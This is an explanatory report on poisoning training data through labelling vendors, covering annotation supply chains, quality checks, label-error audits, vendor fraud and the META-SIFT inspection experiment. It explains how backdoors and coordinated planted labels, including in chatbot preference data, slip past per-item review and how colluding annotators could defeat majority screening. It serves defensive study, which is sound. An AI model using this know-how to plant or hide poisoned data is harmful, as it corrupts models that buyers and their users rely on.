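# Why Poisoned Training Examples Pass Item-by-Item Review, and How a Coordinated Set Can Be Detected

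## How labelled data are bought and checked, and what poisoning is

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model in which an adversary controls part of the training data, either by inserting examples or by modifying existing ones. This definition comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of attacks on such models. A labelled example consists of an input, such as a photograph or a question to a chatbot, and a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give.

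People produce many of these labels by hand. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, count three kinds of work as annotation: sorting or marking up inputs, judging them (such as picking the better of two chatbot answers), and writing new material. According to *Where does AI come from?* (2025), a case study across Europe, Africa and Latin America, the makers of chatbots, search engines and self-driving cars usually buy this work from outside providers rather than employ the annotators themselves.

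### The path of one label

Suppose a company that makes driver-assistance software needs labels for a set of street photographs, and one of them shows a white van.

Labelling begins when the buyer turns its needs into rules for annotators, as Miceli, Schuessler and Yang found during several weeks of fieldwork at annotation companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia (*Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, 2020). Here the rules would list the permitted classes (car, van, truck) and explain how to tell them apart. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 specialists from European companies and research institutes working on automated driving, one of whom gave these same classes as an example where people might label the same vehicle differently. A careful buyer therefore runs a pilot first. In the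 project that *StarFlow* (2025) describes, the buyer and a commercial labelling company spent the first of three months on a pilot with detailed reviews and feedback.

Next the buyer chooses who will label the data. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020) describes three options: an online crowd, vendors, and the buyer's own staff. The guide grew out of a workshop for more than 30 project managers at the financial-data company Bloomberg. Vendors suit private or complicated data, because they sign confidentiality agreements and the buyer can monitor their work closely. A contract may also set targets for quality and speed. Tseng and colleagues warn that paying per item may encourage annotators to work faster, which can lead to accidental labelling errors.

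The vendor may pass the labelling on to others. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes a company, Data Futures, whose headquarters won projects and passed them on to annotation centres. Some projects involved hundreds of annotators and more than fifty thousand annotations a day. In the car industry, a carmaker may use a main supplier, which in turn uses its own supplier. Saeeda and colleagues note that each company uses its own tools, standards and quality controls.

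Workers in the data supply chain may not know who they are working for. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes a worker, given the pseudonym Katya, who answered one firm's job advertisement and ended up working for another, the data company Mercor. She wrote sample questions, ideal answers and grading criteria. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client", and her finished tasks went to other workers for further review. Her case does not seem unusual, since Tech Policy Press' *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy* describes subcontracted workers who do not know which global firm they serve or how large the supply chain is. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, reports that large technology companies also shift contracts between vendors, so the chain itself changes.

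An annotator opens the photograph, draws a box around the van and picks a class. Senior staff at the vendor then check some or all of the work. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025) describes a project that marked personal information in text. Candidates needed a quality score of at least 85% before they could start, and a quality team and quality managers then monitored them. When the vendor delivers a batch, the buyer may compare the labels with its own. *MENLO* (2025), a project on the quality of chatbot answers in 47 languages, compared vendors' judgements with those of its own experts and produced a separate quality report for each vendor. After any such check, the photograph and its label join the training set.

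### The usual checks

Five checks do most of the work along this path.

Gold questions are items with a known answer, mixed into the work to test the annotator. Tseng and colleagues recommend that gold questions make up at least 5% of the queue and look exactly like the other items. An annotator who scores poorly can be retrained or dismissed, or have their whole batch returned.

When two or more people label each item without seeing each other's answers, managers can start by checking the items they disagree on, since those are the most likely to contain a mistake or expose a vague labelling rule. Tseng and colleagues advise managers to read some of the unanimous items too.

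Agreement scores condense those comparisons into one number, with an allowance for luck. A common one is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which two annotators match and p_e is the share on which they would match by chance. If each of them marks one photograph in ten as containing a truck, chance alone produces a match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an observed match of 90% gives a kappa of only about 0.44. Even a high score has a narrow meaning. Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators can agree with one another while all misreading the concept in the same way.

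Adjudication reduces several labels for an item to one. The simplest method is a majority vote, and a more expensive one is to have an expert decide. Dawid and Skene proposed a statistical method in 1979 that estimates how often each annotator mistakes one class for another, for every pair of classes, and weights their votes accordingly.

In the last check, a second reviewer judges a sample of the finished items again. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety filters, project leads did this several times a week, using a random sample of at least 15% of finished items.

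*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) surveyed 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which mentioned human annotation or validation. Of the papers with human annotation, about half computed agreement between annotators, 18% estimated an error rate by inspection and 9% used gold questions. A third mentioned no method of estimating quality. The figures cover only research datasets and only the checks that the papers mention, so commercial projects may well use these checks more. The vendor for *AIMS.au* (2025), a dataset of corporate statements on modern slavery, combined random sampling, test documents and independent double annotation.

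Suppose the second reviewer sees the white van labelled "truck". The reviewer can correct the label, drop the photograph from the dataset, return it to the annotator, or pass it to someone more experienced. Ideally, the reviewer also gives written feedback. Tseng and colleagues recommend sending the annotator a copy of the item and an explanation that cites the relevant rule, and the *Aegis2.0* leads sent brief explanations of this sort. But a reviewer can write such feedback without finding out why the annotator chose "truck".

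Records of the reason seem to be rare. Saeeda and colleagues list "limited review and logging" among the recurring problems in automotive labelling, and their interviewees complained of tools without traceability and of mistakes that recurred because nobody passed the findings on. Harvey and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which practitioners regularly found label errors in public datasets but generally did not document them. This evidence comes from one industry and from public data, and some private vendors presumably keep better records. Tseng and colleagues' guide asks for a time-stamped trail for every work item, but for measuring speed and output.

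### Honest mislabels, planted labels and coordinated sets

An honest mislabel is a wrong label caused by error, carelessness or ambiguity. A planted label is one that an attacker chose for its effect on the trained model. The two can look identical to a reviewer, who in either case might see the word "truck" next to a picture of a van.

A coordinated set is a group of planted examples that push the model the same way, regardless of how each looks alone. For instance, an attacker might plant forty photographs of the same make of white van, each taken on a different street and labelled "truck". Any one of those labels could be a tired annotator's mistake.

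People who study annotation quality have mostly considered honest mislabels. Harvey and colleagues trace annotation problems to five sources: error, ambiguity, impossibility (the input does not allow an answer), subjectivity and the annotator's identity. Saeeda and colleagues sort automotive labelling errors into 18 types. Neither list has a category for deliberate mislabelling. Klie and colleagues mention that an annotator may be "even adversarial", but only in passing, as a reason to prefer statistical adjudication to a majority vote. Leaving out intent is sensible for ordinary quality work, since most wrong labels are presumably honest, but a reviewer who works from such a list will classify a planted label as some kind of honest mislabel.

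### What the attacker changes

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) lists data "purchased from specific vendors" among the sources a buyer cannot simply trust. It divides poisoning by the part of the example that the attacker alters.

- In label-only poisoning the attacker changes labels and leaves the inputs untouched. The white vans are an invented case. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, report a real one, in which a group of extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels under the label "Jewish baby strollers" in order to corrupt Google's image search.
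- In poisoning of input and label together the attacker alters both. For example, the attacker adds a small yellow square to a photograph of a stop sign and changes its label to "speed limit".
- In clean-label poisoning every label is correct for its input as a person would judge it, and the attacker works through the input alone. A photograph of a truck carries the label "truck", but slight changes to its pixels bring it close, in the model's internal encoding, to one particular van that the attacker wants the model to get wrong.

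NIST defines clean-label poisoning slightly differently, as poisoning in which the attacker does not control the labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a shared platform but antivirus software assigns the labels. Under either definition, a reviewer has no wrong label to find.

An attacker's place in the supply chain largely determines which of these they can do. An annotator who only picks classes from a menu is limited to label-only poisoning. A vendor that also collects the photographs could do all three, and so could a worker like Katya, who wrote both the questions and the answers.

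### What the attacker wants

Poisoning attacks also differ in their aim, and here Vassilev and colleagues and Cinà and colleagues use much the same division.

One aim is to lower the model's overall accuracy, which Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning. A simple method is label flipping, in which the attacker supplies examples with wrong labels, but the attacker may need to mislabel a large share of the dataset. The buyer can also notice the damage fairly easily, because standard performance measures drop, but may not know the cause.

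Another is to produce errors on chosen inputs without affecting the rest. Vassilev and colleagues call this targeted poisoning and describe it as "notoriously challenging to defend against". An attacker who controls labels can do it easily, since a handful of examples with the desired wrong label can be enough to teach the model the error. The forty vans are an example of targeted poisoning. A model trained on them might mistake that make of van for a truck and still do well on a general test, because the test contains few such vans.

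The remaining aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues date the first backdoor poisoning attack to BadNets, proposed in 2017 by Gu and colleagues, who added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The model learned to assign that class to any image with the patch. To use a backdoor, an attacker has to poison the training data and later put the trigger into an input. The model can behave normally on all other inputs, in which case a test set without the trigger gives the buyer no reason for suspicion.

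Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over training. The cases they document (Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, Gmail's spam filter, and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal) all involved systems that kept learning from whatever the public sent in. None involved labels that a company had paid for, although there are reports of sabotage by labelling contractors. A vendor or annotator, however, already has the access that an outsider would find hard to get.

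If a reviewer rechecks a random 15% of the delivery of many thousand photographs that hides the forty white vans, they will on average find six of the vans, correctly relabel all six, and perhaps remind the annotators of the difference between vans and trucks. About thirty-four stay in the training set. The errors all concerned one make of van, all ran in the same direction, and perhaps all came from one subcontractor. That pattern would have revealed the set, but a reviewer can see it only by comparing the items. Some of the usual checks do pool items, but an agreement score or an annotator's error rate counts mistakes without recording which inputs they affect or their direction. The Dawid and Skene method does keep the direction, at least for each annotator, but Klie and colleagues found only three datasets whose makers reported using statistical adjudication of any kind.

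## What audits of working labelling projects find

Real datasets contain many honest labelling mistakes, and researchers who recheck well-known datasets keep finding errors that the original checks missed. Forty deliberately wrong labels therefore stand out less than they would in a dataset with no other errors.

### How many labels are wrong

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports a search for label errors in the test sets of ten popular image, text and audio datasets. A program flagged items whose labels a trained model rated as improbable. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged item, or a sample of them for the two largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it, and about half of the flagged items failed this test. Error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST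 (handwritten digits) to about 10% for QuickDraw (quick sketches), and averaged at least 3.3%. The true rates are presumably higher, since nobody checked the items the program didn't flag.

Northcutt and colleagues found errors in about 6% of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) put the figure at about 12%, after seven trained annotators relabelled the same images from scratch with suggestions from AI models. Some of the increase probably comes from the class definitions, which the team rewrote as it went along. But some of the errors would get past almost any reviewer. The team changed one "Saharan horned viper" label to "sidewinder", a snake that looks nearly identical to non-experts, after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

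A driver-assistance company, by contrast, buys bounding boxes as well as class labels. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) rechecked four public datasets that have both, two of which (KITTI and Cityscapes) show street scenes. Annotators marked every object they could see, and at least 11 people then judged the class of each one. The table gives the errors found as a percentage of the original boxes.

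| Dataset | Missing objects | Badly placed boxes | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| COCO | 44.1% | 21.0% | 0.7% |
| KITTI | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |

The figures for missing objects are high partly because they include tiny objects and areas that the original annotators deliberately left out. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only larger objects whose class was fairly certain, the figures fell to between 2.4% and 7.3%.

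A van labelled "truck" is a wrong-class error, which is counted in the last column, where the numbers are small. Forty white vans planted with that label would add about 4% to KITTI's 1,026 wrong-class errors, but about 47% to Cityscapes' 85. A planted set therefore seems harder to hide among cleaner labels, but the buyer could see the increase only after paying 11 people to judge every object.

For text, the main evidence is what dataset makers report about their own work. Among the papers that Klie and colleagues surveyed, the median reported error rate was 6% and the mean 8.27%. These figures are unreliable because the median audit covered only 200 items and no paper justified its sample size statistically. If an auditor finds 12 errors in 200 items, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 10%. The makers of TACRED, a dataset about relations between people and organisations,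 inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of 6.7%. Other researchers later checked the whole dataset and found an error rate of 23.9%. Klie and colleagues recommend inspecting at least 500 items.

Error rates become much less certain when annotators choose the better of two chatbot answers. Developers use such choices, called preference data, to train chatbots towards the answers people like. One widely used public set is HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, with about 160,000 training pairs. Estimates of how many of its labels are wrong differ by a factor of two:

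- *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives 39%. It gives only 3.6% for HelpSteer, another dataset that people labelled.
- *RLTHF* (2025) reports that a trained model disagreed with 25% of the human choices.
- Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, had an AI model judge a random sample from the test portion, and it found fault with 18.4%.

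Some of the disputed labels seem to be real errors. *RLTHF* reversed the disputed 25% and trained a chatbot on the result. Its answers beat the starting model's 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for a chatbot trained on the original labels. The gain could also arise because labels that already agree with one model are easier for another to learn. The number of errors found also depends heavily on the judge. One of the three AI judges that Song and colleagues used counted 191 errors in the test data, but all three agreed on only 38.

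None of these audits asked why a label was wrong, so any planted labels in the datasets would be part of the same totals.

### How often projects use each check

Errors survive partly because many projects use few checks, or at least report few. The table gives the share of papers that reported each check, among the roughly 300 in Klie and colleagues' survey that used human annotators.

| Practice | Share of papers |
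|---|---|
| Agreement scores | 52% |
| A separate step to validate the labels | 41% |
| Pilot study | 22% |
| Correcting faulty items | 22% |
| Training for annotators | 18% |
| Estimating an error rate | 18% |
| Removing poor annotators | 13% |
| Gold questions | 9% |
| Feedback to annotators | 8% |

When several people had labelled each item, 34% of papers settled disagreements by majority vote and 14% by having someone decide. Klie and colleagues could not tell what method another 46% used.

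More recent papers look similar. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing, published between 2018 and 2025. The papers gave the source of the annotators for 90% of tasks, but released the guidelines for only 34% and mentioned training for only 19%, almost the same as Klie and colleagues' 18%. They also often left out details of how researchers resolved disagreements. Kunilovskaya and colleagues stress that researchers may have followed practices that their papers don't mention. The extraction was also imperfect, matching the team's human-made reference answers about 80% of the time.

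Validation is the second most common practice in the table, but a reviewer who can see the existing label may lean towards accepting it. Penquitt and colleagues tested for this by asking some people to classify objects without a suggested class. For Pascal VOC and for kitchen objects in COCO, people were noticeably more likely to choose a class when it was suggested, but for KITTI the suggestion made hardly any difference. The effect may therefore be weak for vans and trucks, and stronger for objects that are harder to tell apart.

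### How one project screened its annotators

Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) describe their screening in unusual detail in *Brexit Means Brexit*. To study how opinions changed on a Reddit forum about Brexit, they paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to label posts as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither. Eight workers labelled each post, and the researchers used the majority label.

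The project began with test batches of 200 posts, which the team used to choose its requirements for workers. It settled on people in four English-speaking countries who had completed at least 1,000 tasks, with an approval rate of at least 98%. With these settings, 79.8% of the labels matched the majority label for their post. (This measure of agreement, unlike Cohen's kappa, makes no allowance for luck.)

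When the real work started, agreement in the first two batches was 74.6% and 71.0%. The team looked through the labels and found that a few very productive workers were not reading the posts. Some clicked at random and others followed a fixed strategy. Their approval rates had not revealed this, because people who post tasks on the site are often reluctant to reject work.

In response, the team calculated how often each worker's label matched the majority of the other workers on the same post. It flagged anyone below 25% as malicious and had their posts labelled again, which raised agreement in the two batches to 87% and 91%. For later batches it admitted only workers with at least 20 earlier labels, at least half of which had matched the majority. It also dropped every post on which fewer than five of the eight workers agreed. The finished dataset has 5,024 posts, of which 78% are "neither",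 18% anti-Brexit and 4% pro-Brexit.

The 25% rule is rather lenient on random clicking. Someone who picks evenly among three classes will match the majority about a third of the time, whichever class the majority chose. After 100 posts, such a worker would have only about a 3% chance of falling below 25%. The rule works best on workers who do worse than chance, such as one who always answers "pro-Brexit". The later 50% requirement should exclude random clickers fairly reliably once they have labelled a few dozen posts.

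A worker who always answered "neither" would match the majority on about 78% of the posts in the finished dataset, comfortably enough to pass both rules. That is higher than the average worker's agreement in the later stages of the project, which was 74% over all posts. Gold questions spread evenly over the three classes would catch this worker, who would get two thirds of them wrong.

That 74% is also a reason for caution about treating low agreement as a sign of bad workers. It was measured after the screening, yet it is slightly below the 74.6% that had first made the team suspicious. Posts about politics are often ambiguous, so a dip in agreement may be due to bad workers or just to difficult posts.

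For a buyer worried about poisoning, the more serious gaps concern annotators who err rarely and annotators who err together.

Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 items, normally matches the majority on 80% of them, and plants forty wrong labels. Even if the majority disagrees with all forty, the match rate drops only to about 77%. That is still well above a threshold of 50%, and honest annotators probably differ from one another by more than this drop of about three points. Like other agreement scores, the match rate would not show that all forty errors concerned one make of van.

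Suppose five of the eight workers on an item agree in advance to give the same wrong label. When the team compares one of the five with the other seven, four of those seven have also given the wrong label, so the colluder matches the majority. Each of the three honest workers disagrees with five of the other seven, so the team counts that worker as wrong. The item also passes the final filter, which requires five workers to agree. If this happened on enough items, the rule would start to remove honest workers.

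On an open crowdsourcing site, five colluders would need some luck or many accounts to end up labelling the same item. A vendor that supplies all the annotators for a project wouldn't need luck or extra accounts. There are ways to detect accounts that act together, but they use information other than the labels.

Annotators can also make the same error without colluding. If most of them mistake a sidewinder for a horned viper, the majority vote will be wrong, and the one annotator who knows snakes will have a lower score than the others.

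### Disagreement without bad intent

The Reddit team could assume that most posts had a right answer, but that assumption is often doubtful for preference data. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes expert spot-checks as the industry's usual way to monitor preference annotators. It explains that these checks work poorly because careful people can legitimately prefer different answers, so an annotator who disagrees with the expert may have done nothing wrong.

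When a comparison is close, careful annotators agree with each other only slightly more often than they agree with someone who guesses. Suppose 60% of careful annotators would prefer answer A to answer B. Two of them will then agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while someone who flips a coin will agree with either of them 50% of the time. If all the comparisons were this close, an expert would need thousands of spot-checks to tell a careful annotator from a coin-flipper. Real datasets also contain clear-cut comparisons, which are much better for testing annotators.

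Liu and colleagues suggest instead checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves. This should help against people who answer at random to save effort, which is the problem they have in mind. It would do little against a saboteur, since someone who always picks the worse answer is consistent.

Inconsistent annotators are not necessarily bad ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of people's judgements about chatbots. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency was skewed in one direction, whereas pure noise should mostly have averaged out.

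Ghafouri and colleagues' explanation does not involve malice. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people readily answer questions on which they have no settled opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people often gave very different answers when asked the same political questions months apart. Others form an opinion on the spot, and the order or wording of the options can sway them. People may also understand the question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and each may apply their own meaning consistently.

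This makes screening harder in two ways. A group of annotators can skew many labels in the same direction without any attack, so a shared tendency doesn't prove poisoning. And a buyer who removes every annotator who looks unreliable may change the labels on much of the dataset without knowing whether the new ones are better.

Working conditions might also produce a shared bias among annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful work could gradually change which answers annotators prefer. If many of them worked under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction, and agreement checks would not remove the effect. This is a hypothesis, and they have not measured any such shift.

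Whether disagreement counts as error depends on why the buyer wants the labels. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that if annotators are there to apply the designers' standards, the designers can overrule an answer they think is wrong, and gold questions make sense. If annotators are there to represent the public, some disagreement is information the buyer wants, and screening by agreement would remove people with minority views along with those who click at random.

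### Carelessness, fraud and sabotage

The workers whom Rizoiu and colleagues flagged and called "malicious" seem to have wanted to be paid for as little effort as possible. Nothing the researchers describe suggests that these workers cared what happened to the finished dataset. Their behaviour is closer to fraud than to carelessness, since a careless annotator still tries to do the job. It also differs from sabotage, where the annotator wants the model to perform worse or behave in a particular way. Most publicly known incidents at labelling vendors are fraud.

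The best-documented case concerns Scale AI, one of the largest vendors. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a 2025 Inc. magazine report on internal documents from Bulba Experts, a project meant to supply Google with work by specialists. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the project with what the documents call spam, including gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT, and many were paid for it. A former manager said that nobody verified workers' degrees, and that Scale's allocation team once "dumped 800 spammers" on the manager's team. Some people the company removed came back by using a VPN to hide their location. Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to remove spam before customers received anything.

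If that is right, Google may have received little of the spam. The report covers what workers submitted, not what the models learned, so the effect on Google's models is unclear even if that is wrong. The motive described in these accounts is money.

TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports on a Business Insider investigation, which found that Scale AI ran projects for major clients through Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. The documents included instruction manuals for annotators and lists that marked individual workers as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". An outsider who edited a manual could, in principle, have misled every annotator who followed it, and the resulting labels would have agreed with one another.

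In 2026, the extortion group Lapsus$ published samples of what appeared to be internal data from Mercor, the company where the pseudonymous Katya ended up, and claimed to have taken up to four terabytes, including source code and database records (Fortune, 2026). Forbes' *Mercor's 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) reports that an early employee embezzled company funds. These incidents involve theft and suspected infiltration rather than altered labels. They are relevant mainly because someone who can get into a vendor's systems to steal data might also be able to change it.

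The most recent reporting is Cox (2026), *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, from the news site 404 Media. Cox spoke in September to three contractors who rate and improve ChatGPT's answers, and also obtained internal documents. One document indicates that the projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. The rules forbid contractors to use AI for the work, and two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for doing so. One said that in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. Another admitted using AI and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the three worked for Mercor, which said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

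The instructions for reviewers go beyond per-item review. Reviewers look for repeated words, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and one document tells them to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They may not use AI-detection software, which the document calls unreliable, and they may not tell contractors which signs they noticed. These signs concern only style and speed, so a contractor who wrote every word personally, at a normal pace, and planted one wrong judgement in fifty would show none of them.

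Contractors who use AI to do their work are also committing fraud for pay, or at least cutting corners. The contractor with the termination letter told Cox that they "just needed a little boost". But if many contractors separately paste their tasks into the same chatbot, their answers will tend to share its mistakes, and a buyer could easily take the matching errors for a coordinated attack.

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer to sabotage the training. At other times they paid no attention and chose at random. They doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating answers too.

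If the account is true, some of those choices were planted labels. But it rests on the word of one anonymous contractor, who described acting alone and not trying to teach the model any particular behaviour. If they often picked the worse answer in clear-cut cases, comparing them with other contractors might well expose them, because they would disagree with almost everybody. If they did it once in every twenty comparisons, it would probably be hard to distinguish from the ordinary disagreement that Ghafouri and colleagues describe.

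As of December 2026, there seems to be no confirmed public case of coordinated poisoning through a labelling vendor. This is some, but not very strong, evidence that such attacks are rare, because vendors and their clients work under confidentiality agreements and have little reason to publicise an attack. They also may not recognise one, because people seldom seem to record why a label was wrong. A company that dismissed a saboteur for disagreeing with everyone else might have recorded the case as "low quality" or "cheating".

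## Experiments in which people inspected poisoned data

Audits of working projects cannot determine how many labels were planted, but researchers can plant poisoned data themselves and ask people to find it. Zeng and colleagues ran the main test of this kind for *META-SIFT*.

Researchers ran these experiments because many defences against poisoning start from a small set of examples that the buyer knows to be clean, and the obvious way to get one is to have people check some of the data. A widely cited survey had also attributed poisoning to the lack of human supervision over datasets, which implies that inspection would prevent it.

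### The META-SIFT inspection test

Zeng and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. They made 16 sets of 1,000 images and poisoned 100 images in each, using a different published attack for each set. They recruited 48 professional inspectors from three data-labelling companies and gave each set to three of them. Each person inspected only one set, so that nobody could learn from an earlier one. A web page showed each image with its label, and the inspector decided whether the image was clean and matched the label.

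| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poisoned images that inspectors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.33% |
| Input and label | 10 | 10.8% |
| Input only | 5 | over 86% |

Inspectors caught 91.67% of the poisoned examples in which only the label had changed. When only the input had changed, they did hardly better than guessing, since someone who flagged a tenth of the images at random would miss 90% of the poison.

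The inspectors also flagged 9.13% of the clean images. Few of these can have been labeling errors already in CIFAR-10, since *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that only 0.8% of the labels in CIFAR-10's test portion differ from the most common answer among about 50 people. It seems more likely that the inspectors, who knew they were looking for tampering, became suspicious of blurry pictures.

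The 91.67% figure is less reliable than it looks because it comes from a single set and three inspectors. Together they made 300 judgements about planted labels and got about 275 right. One unusually careless or careful inspector could have moved the figure by several points.

### Wrong labels without a pattern

In the label-only set, Zeng and colleagues changed each chosen image's label to a random other class. They left out targeted flipping, in which the labels all change in the same direction, arguing that "humans can only classify at a sample-wise level" and would find both kinds equally hard to detect.

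The label-only data contained no coordinated set. Inspectors caught most of the planted labels because they didn't match the pictures, such as a ship labeled "frog", and they would have caught an honest mislabel the same way. The result shows that careful people can find wrong labels, but not that they can tell when those labels belong to a coordinated set.

The two kinds of flipping are also probably not equally hard to spot. Random flipping produces mostly absurd labels, because a truck can end up in any of nine other classes and only "automobile" looks like an easy mistake. Zeng and colleagues tested automatic methods on cats labelled as dogs, and in a tiny picture a cat is presumably harder to tell from a dog than from a ship. The forty white vans are more like the cats labelled as dogs than like random flips, so inspectors might well miss more than 8% of such labels.

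The sets in which both input and label changed did contain patterns, since they came from backdoor attacks, some of which used a visible patch as the trigger. An inspector who noticed the patch on a few images could have looked for it on the rest. Yet inspectors missed slightly more poison in these sets than in the label-only set, which suggests that they relied mostly on the labels there too. This evidence is weak, because other triggers were almost invisible and the 10.8% is an average over all ten attacks.

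### How many flags would be poison

One image in ten was poisoned in the experiment. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would presumably plant far fewer, and this changes what a flag means, even if the inspectors are just as good. The share of flagged items that are poisoned is

share = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

where r is the recall (here 91.67%), f is the false positive rate (9.13%) and p is the share of the data that is poisoned. The table applies the formula to a delivery of 100,000 items with different numbers of planted labels.

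| Planted labels | Planted labels flagged | Clean items flagged | Share of flags that are poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,167 | 8,217 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 917 | 9,039 | 9% |
| 100 | 92 | 9,121 | 1% |

With 100 planted labels, a manager who opened flagged items at random would look at about a hundred before reaching a planted one.

The buyer could have a second inspector check everything the first one flagged, and a third check everything the second one also flagged. If the inspectors' mistakes were independent, the second check would leave 84 planted labels and about 830 clean items, and the third would leave 77 planted labels and 76 clean items. The extra checks would add only about 10% to the number of inspections. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a blurry picture that puzzles one inspector will probably puzzle the next. In a real dataset, accidental mislabels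 would also stay flagged. At the average error rate of 3.3% that Northcutt and colleagues found, 100,000 labels would include about 3,300 of them.

Another option is to delete everything the first inspector flagged, without checking which flags were right. This removes about 9% of the data, including most of the poison. That may be worthwhile for label-only poisoning, but backdoors are more of a problem. If the 100 planted examples carried a trigger and inspectors missed 10.8% of them, about 11 would be left, or 0.012% of the remaining data. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier attacks that worked with 0.01% of the data poisoned, although whether so few examples are enough depends on the attack and on how the buyer trains the model.

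A single missed example can also ruin a defence that relies on a clean set. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that needs 100 clean images for comparison. Replacing one of them with a poisoned image cut the share of poison it caught from 99.95% to 3.11%. If inspectors picked the 100 images from data that was 10% poisoned, with the same error rates they had for backdoors, on average 1.3 of the images would be poisoned, and the chance that none were would be about 27%. A method for training on mislabelled data was less fragile, with accuracy falling from 91% to 82% when 20 of its 100 reference images had wrong labels.

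### When the target is rare

The calculation above assumes that people search equally well however rare the target is. Research on visual search gives good reason to doubt this.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 100 old mammograms, half showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of all the cases the radiologists saw showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in one sitting, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. The two conditions differed in other ways, since the second was obviously an experiment, but laboratory studies have also found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes one in which people missed 7% of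 targets when 50% of displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

The *META-SIFT* sets were also one-tenth poison, so the inspectors might have missed a considerably larger share of it if it had been rarer. They would probably have raised fewer false alarms too, because people who rarely see a target become more reluctant to report one. Even if misses doubled and false alarms halved, only about 1.8% of the flagged examples would be poison in the case with 100 planted labels.

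The effect may be fairly small in practice for wrong labels, because it depends on how common they are overall and reviewers regularly see accidental ones. It may be larger for triggers, because a reviewer could check labels for years without seeing an image with a deliberately added patch, and might not notice the first one.

Gold questions could help here, within limits. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a T among L-shapes in a series of displays, only one in ten of which contained a T. Students found more of the Ts when the researchers mixed in extra displays with a known target and revealed the answer after each one. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. If this carries over to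 labelling, gold questions with obviously wrong labels would help reviewers find other obviously wrong labels, but would help less with vans labelled "truck" and perhaps not at all with patches.

### Larger images and AI reviewers

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one dataset. Its images are only 32 pixels wide, and its ten classes are mostly easy to tell apart. Larger images give an inspector more detail to examine, but real projects often have many more classes.

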